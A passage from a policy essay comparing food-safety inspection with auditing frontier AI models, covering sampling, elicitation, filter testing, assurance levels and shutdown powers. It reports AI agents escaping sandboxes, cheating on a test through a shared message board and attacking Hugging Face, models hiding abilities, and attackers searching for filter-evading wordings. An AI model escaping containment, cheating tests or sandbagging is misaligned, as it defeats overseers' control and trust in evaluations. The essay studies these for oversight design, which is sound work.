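FSIS relied on the same calculation for beef. From 2007 its inspectors tested beef trimmings for *E. coli* O157:H7 by cutting 60 thin slices from each lot they sampled, typically up to 10,000 pounds of meat. The USDA Office of Inspector General pointed out in *FSIS Sampling Protocol for Testing Beef Trim for E. coli O157:H7* (2011) that 60 slices had a 5 per cent chance of missing contamination if it affected 5 per cent of a lot, but a 55 per cent chance if it affected 1 per cent. FSIS said it meant the test only to verify that the plant's carcass washes and steam cabinets worked and to remind plants that the agency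 was watching, never to clear a particular lot. The auditors thought 60 slices were too few even for those limited aims. When a plant's controls are better, contamination is rarer and an inspector needs more slices to find it. FSIS has since replaced the slices with a sampling cloth.

An AI auditor can draw a random sample more easily than a meat inspector can. Food Safety's *N60* (2011), by a vice president of the meat company Tyson Foods, notes that the 95 per cent figure assumes evenly spread contamination and randomly chosen slices. An inspector can't easily reach a random piece of meat in the middle of a 2,000-pound bin, but an auditor can number every saved answer and pick 60 at random, as long as the developer hands over the complete list.

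But auditors also overlook errors. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) someone must read to rule out a 5 per cent rate of flaws. Assuming that human readers detect 80 per cent of flaws and AI readers detect half raised the number to about 75 transcripts for humans and 120 for AI. If the reader detects a share *s* of the flaws, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. The table applies this to a sample of 60.

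| Share of results with an error | Reader notices every error | Reader notices 80% | Reader notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| 1% | 45% | 38% | 26% |

Even the last column may overstate how well AI readers do. In tests by Mohl and colleagues, individual AI readers caught from 17 to 93 per cent of the flaws that humans had confirmed, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

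Scoring errors can be common enough for a small sample to find them. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five public tests of AI systems that operate websites and desktop software. Two AI models reviewed every case, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The researchers found that 15.3 per cent of the failures were wrongly recorded, with a plausible range of 10 to 22 per cent. In most of these cases, the system had done the task but the scoring program rejected a valid answer. In the rest, the task was broken. For example, one task asked for a computer's battery level, but the test machine had no battery information.

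These were ordinary tests of usefulness. Dong and colleagues did not check any recorded successes, so the overall error rate is unknown. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, wrongly recorded failures are more worrying than wrongly recorded successes, because they make a model look safer than it is.

The auditor also has to decide what "redo" means. Scoring the saved answer again can expose a faulty scoring program. Running the model again checks whether the developer's result is repeatable, but a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single different result does not prove an error. If the machine has no battery information, the model will fail the battery task every time, and someone has to read the transcript to see why.

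### Why rerunning a weak test gives the same answer

Suppose a developer gives its model two hours for each task and the model solves 20 per cent of them, but it would have solved 60 per cent with a full day and better software tools. An auditor who reruns a sample of 60 tasks under the two-hour limit will also get around 20 per cent. Rerunning all the tasks would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't show how much more the model could do with extra time and better tools.

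*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, how testers elicited a model's abilities made much more difference to the results than which version of the model they tested. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that a developer should publish its result as a lower bound on what the model can do, along with the test conditions. Outsiders could then at least see how hard the developer had tried to elicit the model's abilities.

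Tasks that are too easy cause the opposite mistake. In CORE-Bench, one of the tests that Mohl and colleagues examined, a model has to reproduce the results of scientific papers. One task required the model to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. The model instead read the labels in the graph's code, without running all three programs. The scoring program correctly marked the answer as right, and would do so again on a rerun, although the model had not shown that it could reproduce anything.

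Mohl and colleagues found this flaw by reading transcripts, so a sample can reveal some problems with validity if the auditor looks at how the model reached its answers. Leaked answers, broken tools and lucky guesses all leave traces there, but an ability that nobody tried to bring out may not.

### What an auditor needs to validate a test

Validating a cooking temperature requires redoing the science behind it. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to test the same ability in a different and more demanding way, and an auditor needs four things to do that.

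The first is a set of tasks that the developer has not seen. A model may do well on familiar questions because it trained on them, or because the developer adjusted it until it passed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest hiding marker data among the questions so that the auditor can detect whether a model has trained on them. The auditor should write down the measures and pass marks before seeing any results, as medical researchers do before a trial. Otherwise people can easily explain away an unwelcome score.

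The auditor also has to do its own elicitation, including further training of the model where possible. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators tried to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. Those who could not train the models judged only one of the five correctly, while training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of every model that was hiding it. Elicitation takes time, and Charnock and colleagues note that Europe's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

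The auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards such as refusals and filters, because a refusal is scored as a failure. This version lets the auditor measure what the model knows, and then separately test how well the safeguards block access to that knowledge. The auditor must also confirm that the version on sale is the one used in the safeguard tests.

Training records help explain a score. In one cybersecurity test, a model broke into a program using a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. The human reviewer could not decide whether this was a legitimate use of public knowledge or a sign that the test had leaked. Records of the training data could show where the key came from. They could also show how much material on dangerous biology got past the developer's data filters, so an auditor would know where to look harder.

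Developers' security concerns need not rule out this access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of risk and propose matching the precautions to the type of access. Google supported their study.

Even an auditor with all four could not prove that a model lacks an ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. If a second, harder test also finds nothing, the first result becomes more believable, but validation can't currently do much more than that.

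### Why sampling suits a filter better than a model

A hog plant sends thousands of carcasses down the same line, so FSIS can infer something about the rest from a sample of 55. A developer releases a few models a year, and each is a new product, so good results for the last three are weak evidence of what the next one can do. The filter that blocks dangerous requests is much more like the slaughter line, because it makes the same kind of decision millions of times and some share of those decisions will be wrong.

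An auditor can estimate that share by testing the filter on requests it ought to block, chosen to represent the dangerous requests that users send. If the filter lets through 12 of 300 such requests (again, invented numbers), its estimated miss rate is 4 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be from 2.3 to 6.9 per cent. If the auditor sent 3,000 requests and 120 got through, the range would narrow to between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent.

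Random sampling of real traffic is inefficient because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users send ten million requests a day and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A filter that misses 4 per cent of the dangerous requests lets 40 through, or one in every 250,000 requests. The auditor would have to read about 750,000 random requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one miss. A more practical method is to have a second AI system flag suspicious requests. The auditor then reads a large share of the flagged requests and a small share of the rest, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Mohl and colleagues used this method on their transcripts. It still works poorly for dangerous requests that both the filter and the second system miss.

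Both methods also assume that tomorrow's dangerous requests will resemble the ones in the sample. But attackers search for wording that the filter will miss, whereas bacteria do not look for a carcass that the inspector will skip. If each new wording had an independent 4 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 would have an 87 per cent chance of finding one that worked, and could then reuse it and pass it on. If 200 of the day's 1,000 dangerous requests copied that wording, the filter would miss all 200, plus 4 per cent of the other 800, for an overall miss rate of 23 per cent. The auditor's original 300 requests would still give 4 per cent.

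Developers can slow attackers' search for a way past the filter by suspending accounts that trigger it repeatedly. But to learn how well the filter resists attack, an auditor has to hire skilled people to attack it, and record how long they take to get through and whether the same trick works on other requests. Brundage and colleagues call for this kind of testing under strong pressure. Charnock and colleagues add that testers can target a filter's weak points if they can examine it directly, though leaked findings would help real attackers.

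Routine sampling can still show when a filter gets worse. A developer might relax the filter's settings, replace it with a cheaper version or route some users' requests differently, and any of these could suddenly raise the miss rate. Large beef companies use their tests similarly. According to Food Safety, a plant that tests 100 lots a day examines 6,000 slices, and several positives close together prompt it to investigate and hold related meat, even meat that tested negative. An AI developer that found a cluster of misses could likewise investigate everything the filter had passed since its last change.

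### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. These levels differ from Charnock's access levels, which describe only what a tester can see. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor does | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
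|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Questions several versions of one system, runs private tests and interviews key staff | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Sees some internal workings, removes safeguards, reruns a sample of the company's tests and interviews staff across the company | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training and sophisticated fraud |
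| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Has full access to every model and may examine any decision | We can see all major training runs, and no large one is missing from the records | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-resistant hardware checks | The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

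They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. The state laws' main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of that, so cost is not a strong objection to AAL-2.

At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, which is verification sampling, and assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Auditors at this level also attack the safeguards and look for models that underperform on purpose, which is partly validation. But higher levels mainly increase confidence that the company has told the truth and left nothing out. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company ran a weak test exactly as it said. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors at every level to choose their own measures and check that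 the tests are sound.

They give three reasons why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. One is that an auditor at these levels must be confident that nothing important is missing, yet an employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a copy of a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers would help. Strict accounting for computing power would also help, because it could expose a secret training run, but it is still technically difficult.

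Another reason is that the information an auditor most needs is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they need far too much computing power for the largest models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have instead tried running tests inside secure hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

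The third is that a company can change its systems at any moment, so a finding can be out of date within days. Auditors would need automatic alerts for important changes, and the field has not agreed on which changes should trigger a new review. A simpler approach is to embed evaluators in the company, as American regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Even embedded evaluators might not notice the USB stick.

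## Where AI differs from meat, and which features carry over

No audit can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so someone has to decide whether to release it on incomplete evidence. Coglianese and Crum would leave most of that decision to the developer and have outsiders check how the developer makes it. Others want independent auditors to verify developers' claims, or the government to approve each model before release.

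### Risk plans, independent audits or approval before release

Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails, which a regulator can put up only if it knows where the road goes. They think no regulator knows that for AI, because AI has so many uses, can fail in so many ways and changes so fast. A fixed rule can also miss the harm it was written to prevent. If the law barred developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate through zip codes, which may correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each company to write and keep revising its own risk plan, which they compare to a dog's leash. Their precedents include food safety and pollution planning, which reduced toxic air pollution in states that required it.

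Coglianese and Crum do not expect companies to do this well without oversight. They warn that a company may "go through the motions" and produce plans that change nothing. They illustrate the value of an outside reviewer with a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not tell what she was, and the person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television. They suggest that a reviewer might have told the company to test more at night. But the reviewer would have had to think of a hazard that the company's own engineers had missed, and the auditor at the peanut plant in Georgia did not know about *Salmonella* in peanuts.

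Their argument works better for AI in general than for frontier models, because they have in mind everything from film recommendations to robots that deliver pizza. A regulator of dangerous capabilities would deal with perhaps a dozen companies, most of which already list the same few threats, so it could reasonably give them all the same test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The speed of change is a better reason for flexibility, since a test that is hard in January may be too easy by autumn. *Trust but Verify* adds that developers have much of the technical expertise.

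Coglianese and Crum also leave room for stricter rules. A regulator could require every chatbot to give a crisis hotline's details when someone asks about self-harm. If a type of AI had a bad record, the regulator could insist on approving the company's plan.

Brundage and colleagues base their case for independent audits on what happens when a company's employees judge its product under commercial pressure. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had let Boeing itself certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Congress limited self-certification in 2020.

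The 737 MAX needed the FAA's approval before it could carry passengers, so its crashes also show that a regulator that relies on a company's own checks can approve a dangerous product.

The best argument for approval is that competition discourages caution. Karpf describes a handful of companies racing to win customers and investors' cash. Amodei, who runs one of them, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". Stanton reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. If one company holds back a model that worries its staff, a rival can take its customers. A standard that every company must meet before release would remove that disadvantage.

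Critics can fairly object that nobody has such a standard for AI. Supporters reply that governments began regulating aircraft and medicines before the safety science was mature, and that companies then developed the science to get approval. This is a good reason to make developers prove that their models are safe. But until the tests improve, the regulator would have to block nearly every model or approve models on weak evidence. Such approval can mislead people, much as the "inspected and passed" mark could on contaminated raw meat.

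The three approaches can be combined, and the choice between them depends partly on whether a mistake can be undone after release. The case for making the developer wait is stronger when the possible damage would last longer.

### How several layers of checking can miss the same hazard

Brundage and colleagues treat food safety mostly as a success. They describe several independent checks on milk. Farmers and dairy cooperatives test the raw milk, the processing plant tests it again on arrival, and government regulators take random samples along the supply chain. These groups use different methods and have different incentives, so one is likely to catch contamination that another misses. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same "defense in depth" for AI.

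If three checks each catch 80 per cent of hazards, only 0.8 per cent get past all three, provided the checks fail independently. But if all three rely on the same list of hazards, a hazard missing from the list gets past every one of them.

The American outbreaks show how easily this can happen. Several layers of checking failed at both the Peanut Corporation of America and Boar's Head. Nestlé's staff had spotted the danger at the Peanut Corporation's plants because they were looking for the right hazard.

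If AI testers all give a model too little time, they may likewise agree on a score that is too low. A second tester is most useful if it uses different tools, asks different questions and has a different source of income from the first.

Brundage and colleagues also recall the Chinese baby formula scandal of 2008, in which milk contaminated with melamine put thousands of babies in hospital. Chinese consumers distrusted domestic milk for at least a decade, including milk from companies that had done nothing wrong. AI developers therefore share some interest in checks that catch the worst developer.

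### Five differences between a model and a batch of meat

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. For example, it can show that a policy that succeeded elsewhere would not work for AI. A comparison with food can be useful in the same way, despite the objection that AI is too different from other industries. Five differences between AI and food matter most.

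**Food hazards are better understood.** Brundage and colleagues say food safety has more than a century of research behind it. Plant operators know that *Salmonella* is dangerous and that enough heat kills it. AI developers are still discovering what their models can do, and they have no control as reliable as cooking. A filter on dangerous requests, like the washes in a chicken plant, reduces the hazard without eliminating it.

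**The size of a bad batch of meat limits the harm it can do.** Boar's Head had a fixed amount of meat to recall, more than 7 million pounds. A stolen or openly published AI model can be copied without limit, and its developer cannot recall the copies. But a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers far faster than a company can recall meat. The case for approval before release is therefore strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because publication cannot be undone.

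**Plants make food in quantity.** Sampling works less well for AI because each new model is a different product, and a model can change after it is tested. Brundage and colleagues report that companies have updated models during evaluations and switched to weaker versions when their computers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. A meat inspector would have the same problem if the plant could change a package's contents after sampling.

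**There are thousands of food plants and only a few frontier developers.** This makes close supervision of AI affordable but comparison harder. FSIS set its first *Salmonella* limits from a national survey of plants, and could compare 20 pilot chicken plants with 64 others. A regulator of six AI companies could not calculate a meaningful average or find a good comparison group. Auditors would also depend on very few clients.

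**An AI model can do damage before anyone sells it.** Contaminated meat can hardly hurt the public while it is still in the plant. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board to cheat on their test. Around 700 joined the attack to try to get the answers. An unreleased model ran 95 per cent of the agents.

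OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on 11 July. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. An automated alert led another team to related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the message board set off a security incident on 5 July. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he expects much worse if more capable agents behave the same way. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess about a rival's accident, though he acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports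 that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A rule that begins at release would not have covered any of these incidents.

### Written plans with limits

The written plan is the easiest part of HACCP to copy, and the largest developers already have one. The fixed limits are harder. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders mostly measure models and seldom verify companies' claims, partly because the claims are too vague. Companies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and say little about how well their safeguards work.

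A regulator could start with what is easiest to measure. It could require a developer to state what share of a fixed set of dangerous requests its filter will block, and to act if the share falls below that number. It could also limit how long staff may take to investigate a security alert and how long a model may run without monitoring. An outsider could check the developer's records against these limits, as with oven temperatures in a meat plant.

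A single number for a dangerous ability is less useful today, because a developer can meet it by choosing an easy test. Until better tests exist, a developer can at least state in its plan, in advance, what evidence would change its decision. Anthropic did not do this for novel biological weapons.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Resident inspectors suit AI better than meat, because AI would need far fewer of them. FSIS used 10,750 staff years in 1993. Putting 20 government evaluators in each of ten AI companies would take 200 people, about 2 per cent of that number. Each evaluator would cost more than a meat inspector, because AI companies pay high salaries for the same skills, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

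Embedded evaluators could also see what happens before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place. Amodei wants them to check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Different teams at OpenAI received the warnings at different times. An outsider who received all of them might have connected them before 11 July, though OpenAI's own security staff had the same opportunity and did not connect them.

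The resident inspectors at Boar's Head repeatedly recorded violations, but the plant kept running, and inspectors tend to report fewer violations at places they already know. A regulator should therefore rotate its AI evaluators between companies and also send in visiting teams. It should pay the evaluators itself, because the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still had to answer to Boeing's managers.

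Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones for most of this work. They argue that private firms can pay more and grow faster, and that spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The Trump administration's opaque reviews in 2026 give the last point some weight. But a government can employ private specialists and still decide where each one works, what they may see and who pays them.

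### The checker's own tests

Testing by the regulator itself would be the most valuable feature to carry over from food safety. FSIS could run its own *Salmonella* tests rather than rely on a plant's figures, and at Supreme Beef its count was well above the company's. AI evaluators are much less independent. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers decide what access to give, and an evaluator may soften its findings to keep that access. Companies have also often declined to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions.

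Even evaluators with access can lose time to practical problems. Brundage and colleagues list limits on the number of requests evaluators may send, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and very large models that time out. A law that gives a regulator the right to test should therefore also require enough computing power, technical support and notice of changes for the tests to work.

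The regulator would have to do its own elicitation and write new tasks that measure something that matters. *Salmonella* on poultry fell, but illness from poultry hardly changed. An AI regulator could likewise report steady improvement on a test that has little to do with real attacks.

### Power to stop work

The Supreme Beef case showed that a regulator needs clear legal authority to stop production, and the Boar's Head case showed that it also needs a rule for when to use that authority. Both lessons apply directly to AI. Setting the threshold is the hard part, because nobody agrees on the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

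A containment failure is a much clearer trigger. Whether a model got out of its sandbox is a yes-or-no question, like whether a sample of ground beef contains *E. coli* O157. The law could require a developer to stop a test whenever a model gains forbidden internet access, and to restart only after someone outside the company agrees that the cause is fixed. That rule would have applied at OpenAI in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

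Such a rule would also interrupt many harmless experiments. For example, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its sandbox, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Graduated powers would reduce these interruptions. A meat inspector can tag one machine without closing the plant, and an embedded evaluator could cut off one test's connection without halting the company's research. A regulator could reserve the power to stop all training for repeated failures or evidence of immediate danger.

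Officials will sometimes be wrong. The FDA withdrew a positive test on lettuce as a false alarm, and Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for shutting off Fable 5. A mistaken shutdown would be expensive for a company that earns most of its revenue from a few models. The developer should therefore see the evidence and have a quick appeal to an independent panel, but the model should stay offline until the panel decides.

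### Who assigns and pays the auditor

The Gujarat reforms would be easy to finance in AI because the companies are few and rich. Each could pay a fee into a common fund, and the regulator could assign each one an auditor at random.

The shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the small number of private evaluators, which often concentrate on particular risks. Choosing auditors by lot achieves little if only one organisation knows how to run the test. The pool may grow if audits become compulsory, as it did for consumer products. The certification mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, now appears on 22 billion products a year. In the meantime, a regulator could choose a lead auditor by lot and let it bring in specialists.

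Rules on evaluators' pay should also cover their other work for the same company. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after hiding its debts, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Arthur Andersen was partly auditing work it had helped design. An AI evaluator that also sells advice on safeguards, or receives free computing power, could have a similar conflict of interest.

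Gujarat's repeat checks are harder to copy. A law would have to require companies to keep each tested version of a model, with its settings, for a fixed time.

### Public results

Food buyers could act on published *Salmonella* results by switching suppliers. Companies that build products on AI models can also switch, but they have little to compare. Brundage and colleagues found that developers report outside tests inconsistently, and they cite analyses suggesting that reporting has got worse. At the time of their study, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors.

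Publicity can also influence job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company, but his account is plausible in an industry where a small number of researchers can choose among employers.

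An AI regulator cannot publish everything, because test questions about weapons could help an attacker, and a detailed account of how testers got around a filter would help even more. The regulator can still publish the result, the date, the model version, how long testers had and what the company removed. If it also publishes incidents, a company that reports honestly may get worse press than one that hides its failures. Companies would gain less from hiding failures if the regulator ran its own tests.

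### Limits on speed

An inspector on the fastest chicken lines has about a third of a second per bird. AI evaluators usually have days or a few weeks per model, but they can have so much material to review that the time per item is similarly short. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Jackson and Ford report that the researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. If the three had divided the entries among themselves, worked eight hours a day and read nothing else, they would have had about half a second per entry.

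They had to use Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity, for much of the reading. OpenAI did not let them use the unreleased model and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had begun weeks earlier. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" near the end, when they received a much more complete set of data. It might have changed again if they had had another week.

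In slaughterhouses, workload per person mattered more for injuries than line speed. An AI regulator should likewise consider the number of testers, their access and their computing power, along with the number of days they have. Extra staff can run more tasks at once, but they cannot shorten every test. If a model needs a full day to show what it can do, and testers must learn from the first attempt before designing the second, the two attempts will take at least two days regardless of staffing.

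At least 20 working days of testing would be reasonable for a major new model. Europe's code of practice treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so 20 working days would have taken up 40 per cent of the time between them. METR's 10 days with Mythos 5.1 took up 20 per cent. Much of the testing could overlap with the company's other work, and a small update would need less. The main objection is that delay keeps a useful product from people, including improvements that help them defend against cyberattacks. This is a reason to let testers in earlier, while the model is still being trained.

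The food evidence is of almost no help in deciding whether governments should limit how fast models improve. A faster slaughter line produces more of the same meat, while faster AI research produces a more capable model that may have new dangers. The argument for slowing AI research therefore has to rest on facts about AI. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on companies spending the extra time on safety, which an outside evaluator would have to verify.

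### AI has nothing like PulseNet

PulseNet can link patients to a meat plant because bacteria carry their genome into the people they infect. An AI model usually leaves no such marker on the harm it helps cause. If a criminal uses a model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators may recover the program, but several models or a skilled person could have written it.

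The table follows an investigation step by step.

| Tracing a food outbreak | Nearest step after an AI-assisted cyberattack | Why the AI step is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| A patient gives a sample | The victim notices the attack and reports it | The attacker may still be hidden, and the victim may fear publicity |
| A laboratory sequences the germ | Investigators study the attacker's software and methods | These can identify the attack tool but often not the model behind it |
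| PulseNet compares strains across the country | Security agencies compare reports | They have no shared marker for a model |
| Investigators follow delivery records | The developer searches its records of use | There may be no records if the attacker runs a copy of the model |
| The company recalls the food | The developer closes the account or withdraws the model | Copies elsewhere keep working |

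Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) faced several of these problems in 2026. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reported that software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Officials may therefore have needed around two months to recognise the rise. Food investigators need three or four weeks to link a *Salmonella* patient to an outbreak and can then look for the supplier.

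The NCSC could identify the main attack software, Artex. Security specialists originally designed such tools to test defences, but the attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. An open model can run on the attacker's own computer, where no developer sees the requests, and a reseller can hide the real customer from the developer. In either case, identifying Artex does not reveal which model the attackers used.

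Even when investigators know which model was used, it may not have caused the harm. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Removing contaminated food prevents the illness, but removing one model might only have sent these attackers to another, so investigators would need to estimate how many attacks the model had added. A regulator therefore could not count every attack as evidence that a developer's safety test had failed.

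Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early project that checks online services for changes in the model behind them. It is the closest thing AI has to a fingerprint, but it works only on a model that is still running. An auditor could use it to detect that a company has altered a model since the last test, but not to identify from a hacked computer which model helped the attacker.

Incident reports can fill part of the gap. Coglianese and Crum propose a compulsory central reporting system and cite the FAA's anonymous reports about pilots who seem dangerous or impaired. State laws already require some reports from AI developers. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took weeks to understand activity on its own computers. Reports from victims, employees and other companies would add information that the developer lacks or would prefer not to disclose. Reports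 should include near misses, which are often the first sign of a serious failure in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Developers could also keep records of use for a fixed period and search them when investigators supply details of an attack, much as investigators used delivery records to get from Taco Bell to a lettuce supplier. This would raise serious privacy questions because people tell AI models about their health and their work. A court or independent body should therefore approve each search. The searches would still miss anyone who used an open model or split a request across several accounts.

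For biological weapons, tracing would come too late, and patients' samples would not show whether an AI model had helped cause the outbreak. PulseNet seems to prevent illness mainly by making companies and regulators more careful. AI developers face a much weaker threat of being caught, so an AI regulator has to rely more on checks before release.
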